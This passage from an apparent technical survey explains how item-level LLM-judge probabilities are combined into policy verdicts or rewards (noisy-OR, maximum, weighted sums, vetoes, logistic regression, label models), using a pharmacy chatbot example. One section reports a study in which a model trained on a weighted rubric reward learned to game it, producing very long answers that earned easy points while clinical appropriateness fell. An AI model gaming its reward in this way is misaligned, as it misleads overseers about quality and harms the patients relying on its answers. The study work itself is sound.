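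The result suggests that the maximum discards useful information, but it isn't a clean comparison with noisy-OR, because the network also used the overall estimate and the rules between categories. Learning from real verdicts may have mattered little, because on two datasets Kang and Li got about the same performance by training the weights on simulated scores. They labelled those scores using the maximum, as unsafe whenever any category was above 0.5.

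### Many small doubts about a clean reply

Suppose a policy has twenty items, and the judge gives a reply with no visible fault a violation probability of 0.02 on each. Noisy-OR gives a probability of 1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33 that the reply violates the policy. The maximum is 0.02. Either can be right, depending on where the small probabilities come from:

| Source of the twenty values of 0.02 | Share of such replies with a violation | Noisy-OR (0.33) | Maximum (0.02) |
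|---|---|---|---|
| Real, independent risks | 0.33 | Right | Far too low |
| One real risk that affects all twenty items | 0.02 | Far too high | Right |
| A judge that never goes below 0.02, when the real risks are 0.001 each and independent | 0.02 | Far too high | Right by coincidence |

In the last case, the maximum works only because the two errors happen to cancel. With sixty items, the true figure would be about 0.06, but the maximum would still be 0.02. The proper fix is to correct the judge's lowest probabilities.

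A judge's scoring formula can include such a floor by design. ShieldGemma's formula for turning token probabilities into a harm score has an optional constant α, which pulls every score towards 0.5. The researchers set it to zero in their tests. With α at 0.02 and the model's temperature at 1, a text to which the model assigns zero probability of harm would still score 0.02 / 1.04 ≈ 0.019. The maximum of twenty such scores would still be 0.019, but noisy-OR would combine them into 0.32.

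*Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) found the same accumulation in audio. The researchers trained networks to detect sounds in short frames of a recording, using labels that listed only which sounds occurred somewhere in the recording. One network combined its frame probabilities with noisy-OR and another took the maximum. In one speech recording, the noisy-OR network gave a certain speech sound a probability of about 0.02 in each of 130 frames, which combined to 0.93. The network therefore treated the sound as detected, although no single frame gave good evidence for it.

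Neighbouring frames also contain much the same sound, so noisy-OR counted one false alarm several times. In the speech test, the noisy-OR network got 91.5% of speech sounds wrong, against 40.7% for the network that used the maximum. But when the task was just to name the sounds, such as a train horn, in a whole recording, the two performed about equally. Their F1 scores, which combine missed sounds and false alarms, were 49.6% for noisy-OR and 50.1% for the maximum. The researchers had tuned a separate threshold for each sound. A team that trains a judge through noisy-OR using only overall verdicts could similarly get good verdicts from item probabilities that mean little.

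Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem limits noisy-OR to small collections. Most policies have far fewer items than a recording has frames, but the twenty items in the example are already enough for the choice of rule to change the verdict.

The pharmacy can find out which answer is closer by having people check whole replies. Among 50 replies with an estimated violation probability of about 0.02 on each of the twenty items, noisy-OR predicts about 17 violations and the maximum predicts one. Checking a single item is much less informative, because even if its true violation rate is 0.02, there is a 13% chance of finding no violation in 100 replies.

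If some items share a doubt and others don't, a team can combine the two rules by taking the maximum within each group of linked items and applying noisy-OR across the groups. For twenty items in four groups of five, this gives 1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 0.08. If the pharmacy's item 5 and its duplicate, item 6, are in one group, the violation probability stays at 0.343. The team has to group the items carefully, because if items in a group have separate risks, the maximum counts only the largest.

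False alarms also accumulate across items when you take the maximum, because it flags a reply whenever any item's violation probability crosses the threshold. If each of twenty items wrongly crosses it on 2% of clean replies, and these errors are independent, the maximum flags 33% of clean replies. The 2% here is how often an item wrongly crosses the threshold, not a violation probability for one reply.

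Checking a response repeatedly while the chatbot is still writing it has a similar effect. *AERIC* (2026), a study of early detection of harmful dialogue, includes a comparison system that runs ShieldGemma after every eight tokens and takes the maximum score across four harm types. It raises an alarm at the first unsafe result, so a 400-token response gets 50 chances of a false alarm. Each check rereads the earlier text, so the errors are correlated and false alarms should grow more slowly than with 50 independent checks. But later checks can't cancel an earlier alarm.

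## Weighted sums of item scores

Developers most often score a checklist with a *weighted sum*. Each item has a weight w_i for its importance, and a response earns the weight of every item it satisfies. Dividing by the total weight puts the score between 0 and 1:

overall figure = (w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_n p_n) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

With equal weights, the score is the arithmetic mean, which is 0.922 for the pharmacy reply. If the pharmacy gave items 2, 3 and 4 a weight of 3 each, item 5 a weight of 2 and item 1 a weight of 1, the score would be 0.921. The weights hardly matter here because the item probabilities are similar. Whatever the weights, the score lies between the lowest and the highest item probability.

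### The expected share of points

As before, let X_i be 1 if the response satisfies item i and 0 if it does not, and let W be the total weight. The share of points that the response really earns is

T = (w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2 + … + w_n X_n) / W

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of X_i is p_i, so

average of T = (w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_n p_n) / W

This step doesn't require the items to be independent. For two items, the average of X_1 + X_2 is 2 × P(both) + P(only the first) + P(only the second). Since p_1 = P(both) + P(only the first) and p_2 = P(both) + P(only the second), this average equals p_1 + p_2, however large P(both) is. The same argument extends to weights and to more items.

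In the 100 versions of the facts used earlier, the pharmacy reply has 39 violations among 500 item checks, so the expected share of items satisfied is 461/500, or 0.922. This share is the same whether the violations fall in 39 different versions or overlap in 20, but the probability of full compliance is 0.61 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

The weighted sum therefore does not need the product rule's main assumption, that items are independent. Dependence between items affects only how far the actual share is likely to be from the average. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) notes that errors average out across equally weighted criteria when they are independent, but not when they are linked.

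### A reply that breaks one rule in ten

A reply that certainly violates one of ten equally weighted items and satisfies the rest scores 0.90, although it has no chance of complying. Very different replies can have the same mean:

| Reply | Mean | Probability of full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nine items at 1.00, one at 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ten items at 0.90, with independent doubts | 0.90 | 0.35 |
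| Ten items at 0.90, with one doubt shared by all | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Like the other power means, the arithmetic mean is never lower than the probability of full compliance. For n equally weighted items with mean probability m, the Boole-Fréchet lower bound on the probability of full compliance is 1 − n(1 − m).

To guarantee a 0.90 probability of compliance this way, a team would need a mean of 0.99 on ten items or 0.995 on twenty. As with the geometric mean, a fixed threshold becomes more lenient as the policy gains items, because one certain violation lowers the mean by 0.20 on a five-item list but only 0.05 on a twenty-item list.

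### How developers choose the weights

According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion in OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for behaviour such as giving harmful advice. The scorer adds the points of every criterion that the response meets, divides by the sum of the positive points, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the last step differently, with the limits applied only to the average over all conversations, so a single conversation can have a negative score. If two conversations score −0.5 and 0.9, their average is 0.45 when the limits apply to each score and 0.20 when they apply only to the average.

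Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of turning a checklist into a reward for training a language model. In *explicit aggregation*, a judge answers each criterion separately and a formula computes the weighted share of criteria met. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole checklist with its importance labels and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall on medicine and science. The researchers describe fixed weights as easier to control but potentially brittle.

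Their weights also conflict with their definition of "essential". Under the instructions for writing medical checklists, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid. But for a list with two essential, three important and two optional criteria and one pitfall, the total weight is 5.6, so a response that misses one essential criterion and meets all the others still scores 0.82.

The importance labels may not have helped much in training either. On a HealthBench subset, a model trained on checklists without the labels scored 38.8%, while one trained with them scored 37.2%. A model trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9%.

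In *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 203 research tasks from work and daily life, human annotators gave each of the 4,014 items a weight between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. The benchmark averages the weighted share over tasks, and the best of twelve AI systems scored 63.4%. Annotators also marked items as "must have" or "nice to have". This label goes to the judge but doesn't enter the formula, so a report can miss a "must have" item and still score well.

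When people ranked the reports of seven systems on 30 of these tasks, their overall ranking had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the benchmark's. This supports using the weighted share to compare systems over many tasks, but gives little support for using it to judge whether a single report meets its requirements. The comparison also doesn't show whether the annotators' weights did better than equal weights would have.

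Even with equal weights, some items influence a ranking more than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures an item's influence by the gap between the judge's average score on responses that satisfy the item and on those that violate it. If the judge averages 0.95 and 0.15 on a clear item but 0.60 and 0.50 on a vague one, the clear item has eight times the influence. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gaps in probability averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.35.

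Unequal influence isn't necessarily a fault. If the probabilities are calibrated, a small gap reflects real doubt, and the mean is still the expected share of items satisfied. When Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale every item to the same gap, the share of response groups that the judge put in exactly the right order fell from 74.6% to 71.7%. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise in that item's scores. Replacing the probabilities with yes/no verdicts lowered the share far more, to 31.4%, because many responses then tied.

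Compared with equal weights, the benchmark's official importance weights lowered the share of exactly correct orders in four of ten settings, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. But the correct order in this test depends only on how many items each response satisfies, which favours equal weights. The result therefore doesn't show that importance weights reflect importance poorly.

### How minor items make up for a grave failure

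*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls it *compensation* when a response misses a critical criterion and earns the points back on easier ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions, with a weighted sum of yes/no verdicts as the reward. They then used HealthBench to measure "coverage", the score on each conversation's own criteria, and "appropriateness", the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

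Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote answers about four times as long. It replied to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

The reward was already higher for such answers before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward. Naming one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. For comparison, paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point.

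Changing the weights didn't help, and appropriateness ended at 25.3. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help either, and left it at 27.1. But when the researchers grouped the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it, appropriateness reached 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model's score.

Under a weighted sum, raising one item's probability by 0.10 always adds a tenth of that item's weight to the score. In an all-or-nothing group with independent items, the same increase adds a tenth of the group's weight multiplied by the probability that the response meets every other item in the group. An easy item therefore adds little to the score if the response is likely to fail a hard item in the same group.

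The experiment doesn't show that groups have to be scored all-or-nothing. The full method, which also rewrote each group as a single requirement with its own failure condition, scored 36.8. A version with partial credit for each group scored 36.3, and a single rating of the original checklist scored 36.7. The harm seems to come from scoring each item separately and adding up the results. All of these versions scored well below the untrained model's 54.1, although they had higher coverage.

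Training on the score also makes compensation worse than in ordinary policy checking, because the model can learn over many attempts which points are easiest to earn. This doesn't happen to a chatbot that isn't trained on the score, though a developer could produce the same effect by repeatedly rewriting its instructions to raise the score.

Partial credit is useful in training because it rewards improvements in answers that are still wrong, but a verdict on compliance doesn't need it. In one experiment, merging every criterion into one all-or-nothing group meant that, for about two thirds of the sets of responses to the same prompt, every response in the set received the same reward. Those rewards gave training no basis for favoring one response over another.

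### Repairs tested on one reply

Suppose the pharmacy adds five service items to its five policy items, such as whether the reply is polite, whether it is short and whether it is in plain words. A new reply to the customer with the sore back satisfies all five service items but probably gives too high a dose. The judge gives it 0.10 on item 3, 0.99 on each of the other policy items and 1.00 on each service item. The original reply keeps its policy probabilities and gets 0.80 on each service item.

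| Rule | Overdose reply | Original reply |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all ten items | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Five points per policy item, one per service item | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Minus ten points per policy violation, plus one per service item | 0 | 0.02 |
| Zero if any policy item is below 0.5, otherwise the mean of the service items | 0 | 0.80 |
| Probability that all policy items hold × mean of the service items | 0.10 | 0.53 |

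With equal weights, the overdose reply ranks first. Giving the policy items more weight reverses the order, but the overdose reply still scores 0.84 because even a violation that is certain removes only 5 of the 30 points. At a threshold t, violating one item fails an otherwise perfect reply only if that item has more than 1 − t of the total weight. At a threshold of 0.8, at most four items can have that much weight.

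Large negative weights are stronger. If the penalty for one violation exceeds all the points a response can earn, the violation always brings the score down to zero. HealthBench's scale can't guarantee this, because a response that earns all of 40 positive points and incurs a penalty of 10 still scores 0.75. Penalties are also weaker if the policy contains nothing else. In that case, Rao and Callison-Burch's formula starts at 1 and subtracts the share of penalty points incurred, so one violation among ten items with equal penalties again scores 0.90.

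Putting probabilities into a formula with large penalties can also make the score too low. The original reply has 0.39 expected policy violations, which subtract 3.9 from its 4 expected service points and leave it with a score of 0.02. But no actual outcome can score below zero, so the reply scores 0 if it has at least one violation and keeps its service points otherwise. If the policy items are independent of each other and of the service items, the average over these outcomes is 0.657 × 0.80 = 0.53. The expected-share result doesn't hold once a formula cuts scores off at zero, so a team should apply that limit to each possible outcome before averaging.

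Veto items are a more direct way to do the same thing. *CARE* (2026), a training method, multiplies the ordinary checklist score by the 0-or-1 verdicts on items that guard against gaming the reward, so one violation makes the whole score zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, gives weighted partial credit for positive items but cancels that credit if the judge confirms a pitfall.

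A veto based on probabilities needs a cut-off, and small differences around it have large effects. The overdose reply would score 0 if item 3 had a probability of 0.49, but 1.00 if the probability were 0.51, despite a 49% risk of an unsafe dose. Like the minimum, a veto with a cut-off does not reflect how many items are in doubt.

The last rule in the table avoids the cut-off by multiplying the service score by the probability that all veto items hold. If the service items are independent of the veto items, the result is the expected service score when violating any veto item reduces the score to zero. The probability can come from the product rule or, when doubts about the veto items are linked, one of the other methods.

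This figure works for ranking replies, but it still lets better service make up for a lower chance of complying. A reply with a 0.65 chance of complying and perfect service scores 0.65, while one with a 0.95 chance and a service score of 0.60 scores 0.57. For a verdict, the pharmacy should compare only the probability that all policy items hold with a threshold. It can then use the service score to choose among the replies that pass.

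### Giving uncertain answers less weight

Pan and colleagues base each item's weight on how stable the judge's answers are, not on the item's importance. They take the majority answer across six paraphrased prompts as the verdict on an item and count a three-three split as satisfied.

To set the weights, the researchers used about 2,000 labelled item answers from 200 prompts. For each one, they measured the distance between the share of yes answers and the correct label. For a new item, they measure the distance between the share of yes answers and the majority verdict, and the weight is

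weight = (1 + number of labelled answers with at least that distance) / (N + 1)

N is the number of labelled answers. A unanimous verdict has a distance of 0 and gets a weight of 1. If 300 of 2,000 labelled answers have a distance of at least 1/3, and 200 have a distance of at least 1/2, a four-two split gets a weight of 0.15 and a three-three split gets 0.10. The final score is the weighted share of satisfied items.

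If the labelled answers are representative of new ones, the probability that a verdict is correct and also gets a weight of α or less is at most α. But wrong verdicts are not guaranteed to get low weights. For example, if the judge makes the same mistake under all six prompts, its wrong answer gets a weight of 1.

The researchers tested the method on pairs of responses for which the better one was known, giving half credit for ties. The table shows accuracy with equal weights, followed by accuracy with the new weights:

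| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen 3.8 Max | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.780 → 0.802 | 0.791 → 0.819 | 0.803 → 0.818 |
| ResearchQA | 0.633 → 0.698 | 0.609 → 0.692 | 0.630 → 0.680 |
| RM-Bench | 0.729 → 0.792 | 0.744 → 0.786 | 0.731 → 0.757 |
| RewardBench, hard chat subset | 0.766 → 0.810 | 0.782 → 0.810 | 0.760 → 0.788 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions subset | 0.625 → 0.759 | 0.679 → 0.721 | 0.730 → 0.769 |

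Accuracy rose in all fifteen cases. Some of the gains rest on few examples. ResearchQA has only 169 pairs, and DeepSeek's improvement there amounts to about eleven. The quality of the items mattered more than the weights. When a model rather than people wrote the RubricBench items, DeepSeek's accuracy with equal weights fell from 0.780 to 0.501, and the new weights raised it only to 0.515.

Giving vague items lower weights can help with ranking, as an invented example shows. Reply A clearly satisfies a factual item that reply B clearly violates. On two vague items about tone, the judge favours B, with four yes answers out of six for B and two for A. If all items count equally, B wins by two items to one. If the factual item has a weight of 1 and each tone item has a weight of 0.15, A wins with 0.77 of the total weight against 0.23 for B.

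Averaging the shares of yes answers also ranks A first, 0.56 to 0.44. Pan and colleagues didn't compare their method with this simple average, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement requires their weights and how much would come from keeping the judge's uncertainty instead of rounding it to a verdict.

In compliance checking, giving uncertain verdicts lower weights can hide the items that need attention. Suppose the judge unanimously accepts items 1 to 4 of a pharmacy reply but answers yes to item 5 under only two of the six prompts. The majority verdict on item 5 is a violation with a weight of 0.15, so the reply scores 4 / 4.15 = 0.96. It would have scored 0.80 if the judge had been certain of the violation, and 1.00 if the prompts had split three to three. With a threshold of 0.90, the reply passes because the judge is unsure, even though its probability of complying is at most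 0.33 if the share of yes answers is an accurate probability.

Ignoring an item that the judge can't settle loses little when comparing two replies, because the item provides little evidence about which is better. But if a single reply has to follow every rule, that doubt is a reason to withhold approval or ask a person to check the item.

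## Combiners fitted to labelled verdicts

A *fitted combiner* is an aggregation rule whose parameters a team estimates from responses with known overall verdicts. The product, the minimum and the weighted sum treat the item probabilities as correct and combine them by a formula chosen in advance. A fitted combiner uses them as evidence about the verdict. If the judge often answers no to item 5 on replies that reviewers accept, a no on that item will have little effect on the combined verdict, whatever probability the judge gave it. A team can also fit the link strengths of noisy-OR to verdicts, but most fitted combiners use a more flexible formula.

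### Adding up evidence

Suppose the pharmacy's reviewers have given overall verdicts on 1,000 replies and accepted 800. Before anyone looks at the judge's answers, the odds of compliance are 800 to 200, or 4. Bayes' theorem multiplies these odds by a ratio that shows how much more common the judge's answers are among compliant replies:

odds(compliant given the answers) = 4 × P(answers given compliant) / P(answers given non-compliant)

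If the answers are independent given the verdict, this ratio splits into one ratio per item. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of log-odds, where a_i is the judge's answer to item i:

log-odds(compliant given the answers) = log 4 + Σ log [P(a_i given compliant) / P(a_i given non-compliant)]

Statisticians call this method *naive Bayes*. Here are invented figures for items 4 and 5:

| Judge's answer | Share of compliant replies | Share of non-compliant replies | Ratio | Log of ratio |
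|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 4: yes | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.64 |
| Item 4: no | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Item 5: yes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| Item 5: no | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | −1.95 |

The starting log-odds are 1.39. Two yes answers bring the total to 3.13, a probability of 0.96. A yes on item 4 and a no on item 5 give 0.08, a probability of 0.52. That probability is reasonable even with a failed item, because the judge gives this pair of answers to 76 of the 800 compliant replies and 70 of the 200 non-compliant ones.

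The product rule assumes that the doubts about the items are independent for a given response. Naive Bayes assumes that the answers are independent among compliant replies and among non-compliant ones, and a strict policy breaks this assumption even if the judge never errs. Suppose items 4 and 5 are the whole policy, and of the 200 non-compliant replies, 60 violate only item 4, 120 violate only item 5 and 20 violate both. Two correct yes answers then guarantee compliance. But 60% of the non-compliant replies satisfy item 4 and 30% satisfy item 5, so naive Bayes estimates that 18% of them, or 36 replies, satisfy both. It gives a reply with two yes answers a probability of 800/(800 + 36), or 0.96, instead of 1.

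Overlapping items cause a larger error. If the pharmacy adds item 6, which repeats item 5, a no on both subtracts 1.95 twice. The second subtraction lowers the probability from 0.52 to 0.13 without any new evidence.

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, tested naive Bayes on overlapping criteria. A language model graded search results on exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, and the researchers tried three ways of combining the four grades. They then ranked search systems by the combined labels and compared the ranking with one based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.992 when the model combined the grades itself, 0.987 for a sum with tuned cut-offs and 0.984 for naive Bayes. These differences are tiny, and rank correlation can be high even when many individual labels differ from the human ones. The method with the highest correlation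 matched the human label for only 39% of results.

### Logistic regression on the items

*Logistic regression* keeps the sum but estimates all the weights together. With ℓ_i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) for the log-odds of item i, the formula is

log-odds(compliant) = b_0 + b_1 ℓ_1 + b_2 ℓ_2 + … + b_n ℓ_n

A program finds the values of b that make the reviewers' verdicts most probable. A weight of 1 leaves the judge's log-odds unchanged, and a weight below 1 reduces their influence.

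Using only items 4 and 5, the pharmacy can score its original reply from probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, which are log-odds of 2.20 and 1.39. If the fit gives b_0 = −1.2, b_4 = 0.5 and b_5 = 0.9, the total is −1.2 + 1.10 + 1.25 = 1.15, a probability of 0.76. If the pharmacy adds item 6, a duplicate of item 5, and fits again, the two copies share the weight of 0.9, for instance 0.45 each, and the reply still gets 0.76. When items overlap only partly, an item's weight shrinks to what it adds beyond the others.

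The result doesn't have to lie within the Boole-Fréchet bounds. If the judge scores item 5 too low, the correct overall probability can be above 0.80.

Item probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so a team has to limit them to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99. Penalizing large weights also helps, because it keeps a few odd replies from dominating the fit. Roy and colleagues used such a penalty when they tested how well their criteria predicted human preferences. They took the difference between two responses' scores on each criterion, fitted a penalized logistic regression to 1,000 pairs, and chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

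### Strict rules and additive scores

Adding log-odds lets strong evidence on one item make up for a violation of another. Consider two replies under a policy with only two items:

| Reply | p_1 | p_2 | Sum of log-odds | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.05 | 3.96 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 3.98 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

A logistic regression that weights the items equally gives these replies almost the same score, although reply A almost certainly violates item 2. This happens because log-odds have no upper limit, so item 1 can contribute any amount to the score.

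A simple remedy is to replace the log-odds with log p_i. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a satisfied item contributes almost nothing, while a likely violation subtracts a lot. The sums become −3.00 for reply A and −0.26 for reply B. With a weight of 1 on every item, the sum is the logarithm of the product. Smaller weights correct for overlap. If items 5 and 6 each get a weight of 0.5, their joint contribution to the product is 0.80^0.5 × 0.80^0.5 = 0.80, the same as one of them would contribute with a weight of 1.

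Another option is to include interaction terms. A term such as b × p_1 × p_2 adds credit for item 1 only to the extent that the response also satisfies item 2. But each pair of items needs its own weight, so five items require 10 interaction weights and twenty require 190.

Even a full set of interactions, with a term for every combination of criteria, can't fit every sensible way of scoring. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) prove that the best model of this kind still has a large error on some scores that never fall when a criterion improves. In their simplest example, a linear model that ranks grades of 1 and 2 on two criteria above grades of 2 and 1 must also rank 2 and 3 above 3 and 2, though an evaluator might weigh the criteria differently at higher grades. The proof covers worst cases, and a strict product isn't one of them because its logarithm is a sum.

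Kitch and Shah's own method can fit any function in which a better grade never lowers the score, but it pulls the fit towards a linear model by an amount chosen on held-out data. In simulations, it matched linear regression when the true score was linear and clearly beat it when the true score followed either of two standard economics formulas, a minimum or a weighted product. On hotel ratings, it removed up to 69% of the error that a better model could avoid, but that error was small compared with the disagreement between guests.

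A team using logistic regression can impose the same condition by requiring every item weight to be zero or positive. Without this constraint, a few unusual replies or two overlapping items can produce a negative weight, and then violating that item would raise the score.

Small decision trees suit policies with exceptions, because an exception matters only when the main rule is broken. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) describes trees in which each node is a question that the judge answers with yes, no or unknown. A program picks the questions that best separate the labelled outcomes. One policy in the paper's tests bans adverts that promise to make people taller, except when they concern children's growth. Given this policy as a single question, the judge flagged 42 of 65 listings, 24 of them wrongly. Splitting it into one question about the claim and one about the exception reduced false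 alarms to 5, but the judge missed 3 of the 18 violations. It missed one because it gave the exception a probability of 0.51, although the listing mentioned no child. A tree that follows the more likely answer ignores how uncertain the judge was.

On a larger test of whether written rules apply to a user's situation, a fitted tree was right in 67.7% of 8,276 cases. The same judge was right in 68.2% when the researchers asked it for the decision directly. The tree didn't improve accuracy there, but it showed which answer led to each mistake.

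### Rule-Based Rewards

In 2024, Mu and colleagues fitted a combiner to produce a reward for training a chatbot. Depending on the request, their policy called for a brief, firm refusal, a more empathetic refusal for users who might harm themselves, or a helpful answer. They built the reward in four steps:

1. A judge, which they call a grader, estimated the probability that each of a list of statements was true of a response, such as "contains judgmental language". The researchers tuned its prompts on the 518 hand-labelled responses described earlier.
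2. They grouped the statements into five classes, from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content". They multiplied the relevant probabilities for each class, then rescaled the five products to add up to 1. If the products were 0.60, 0.16, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the ideal class would get 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.
3. They had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and a response with disallowed content. The policy determined their order, so nobody had to rate them.
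4. They fitted one weight to each statement and class probability, between 18 and 23 weights for each type of response, so that better responses would score higher.

The total reward is the weighted sum of these probabilities plus a score for helpfulness from a separate model. For each pair of responses to a prompt, the fit minimizes

loss = max(0, 1 + total of the worse response − total of the better response)

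The loss is zero once the better response's total is at least 1 higher than the other's. If the totals are 2.5 and 2.0, the loss is 0.5. Fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

The total ranks responses and is not a probability of compliance. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the losses unchanged, so no total separates compliant responses from non-compliant ones. A pharmacy that wanted a verdict would have to fit the combiner to verdicts instead of rankings.

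The researchers also trained chatbots with weights they had set by hand, from 1 for the ideal class down to −1 for disallowed content. On a score that balances safety against needless refusals, the chatbot trained with fitted weights got 94.1, compared with 93.1 for the hand-set weights and 92.9 for the same weights multiplied by ten. These gaps are about as large as the standard errors. The share of refusals with ideal style differed far more, at 76.7% with the fitted weights, 2.9% with the hand-set weights and 67.5% with the multiplied ones. Since multiplying by ten closed most of the gap, fitting may have improved style mainly by making the weights large enough to matter next to the helpfulness score.

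### LLM-Rubric

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) fitted a small neural network to predict how satisfied individual people would be with a chatbot's technical support. Eight of its nine questions covered qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and the ninth covered overall satisfaction. Most had answers from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 gave a probability for every possible answer. For the training data, 24 trained annotators made 741 annotations of 250 artificial conversations.

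The network passes all the answer probabilities through two hidden layers. Each layer's weights are the sum of a part common to all annotators and a part specific to one of them, so the network can represent one annotator who rarely gives a 4 and another who hates long answers. It outputs the probability that a given annotator would choose each rating. The researchers first trained the network to predict the answers to all nine questions, then trained it to predict only the overall rating.

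| Prediction of the overall rating | Error, artificial conversations | Error, real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average rating | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5's own overall answer | 0.856 | 0.901 |
| Network using only the overall question | 0.801 | 0.784 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.396 | 0.422 |

Errors here are root-mean-square errors on the 1–4 scale. GPT-3.5's own answer did worse than a constant guess, and correcting that answer alone helped little. The full network halved the error. Removing its annotator-specific parts raised its error on the 223 real conversations to 0.601. Removing the question about whether the chatbot gave citations instead raised it to 0.573, while removing the question about redundancy made no significant difference.

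The reported halving of the error is less certain than it looks. On artificial conversations, the network's predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with the real ratings. If a constant guess has an error of 0.82, predictions with that correlation on the same data can't have an error below about 0.75, though the two measures may come from different calculations.

The network's probabilities were well calibrated on artificial conversations, but they predicted particular people's ratings. When the target is satisfaction, it is useful to know that one annotator would give a 2 and another a 3. A written policy is supposed to have one right answer, so the pharmacy would want to identify a reviewer's strictness and remove it rather than reproduce it.

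### Fitted and fixed rules on the same answers

A fair test of fitting keeps the item scores the same and changes only the rule that combines them. *EcomWriteBench* (2026) does this for online-shopping texts that judges had scored on several abilities. With equal weights, the combined scores agreed with human preferences on 82.5% of pairs from 68 tasks. Agreement rose to 85.2% with weights fitted on the other tasks, 87.1% with weights fitted on other tasks in the same category, and 89.0% with weights fitted to each task. More than half of the total gain therefore required preference labels from the same category or task.

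Telling the judge which attributes matter may work less well than fitting weights to its scores. *JudgeProfile* (2026) used training labels to choose six attributes for each data source. Listing these six in the judge's instructions gave accuracies 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points lower than those from a fitted weighted sum of the judge's scores on them. Both methods used the same labels, with a median of 2,131 training pairs per source.

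With very few labels, fitting is a gamble. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write 50 programs for each of 26 design tasks, such as a bedroom with matching nightstands. Each program checked whether a layout met the whole description, so these are rival verdicts rather than items. The researchers combined them using about ten labelled layouts per task. The table gives average F1 scores:

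| Method | Room layouts | Posters |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no labels | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Best single program on the labelled layouts | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Weaver, which also uses unlabelled layouts | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Logistic regression was the best method on 4 tasks and the worst on 9. Ten labels are too few to determine 50 weights, and the method remained erratic with up to 50 labels. But on two poster tasks it scored 0.93 and 0.95, while the majority vote scored 0.06 and 0.20. The majority vote does badly when most programs reject good layouts, because it gives those programs the same influence as the few that work.

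These three studies used preferences or rival verdicts, and none included a product of item probabilities. They support fitting a combiner when there are plenty of labels for the task, but they don't show that a fitted combiner beats the product at checking a strict policy.

### Combining without labels

A *label model* estimates how accurate several voters are from how often they agree. Suppose three judges each give an overall verdict on the same replies, their errors are independent given the true verdict, and each is equally accurate on compliant and non-compliant replies. If their accuracies are a_1, a_2 and a_3, judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong:

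agreement = a_1 a_2 + (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)

With c_i = 2a_i − 1, this becomes 2 × agreement − 1 = c_1 c_2. If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of replies, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then c_1 c_2 = 0.48, c_1 c_3 = 0.32 and c_2 c_3 = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c_1² = 0.64, so c_1 is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Judges 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time. The calculation needs no labelled replies, but one must assume that the judges do better than chance, since accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement.

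The best-known label model, by Dawid and Skene (1979), drops the assumption that all judges are equally accurate. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes it, the model estimates how common each verdict is and how often each judge gives each answer under each true verdict. It starts from the shares of votes, uses them to estimate the judges' error rates, updates the verdicts using those rates, and repeats the last two steps.

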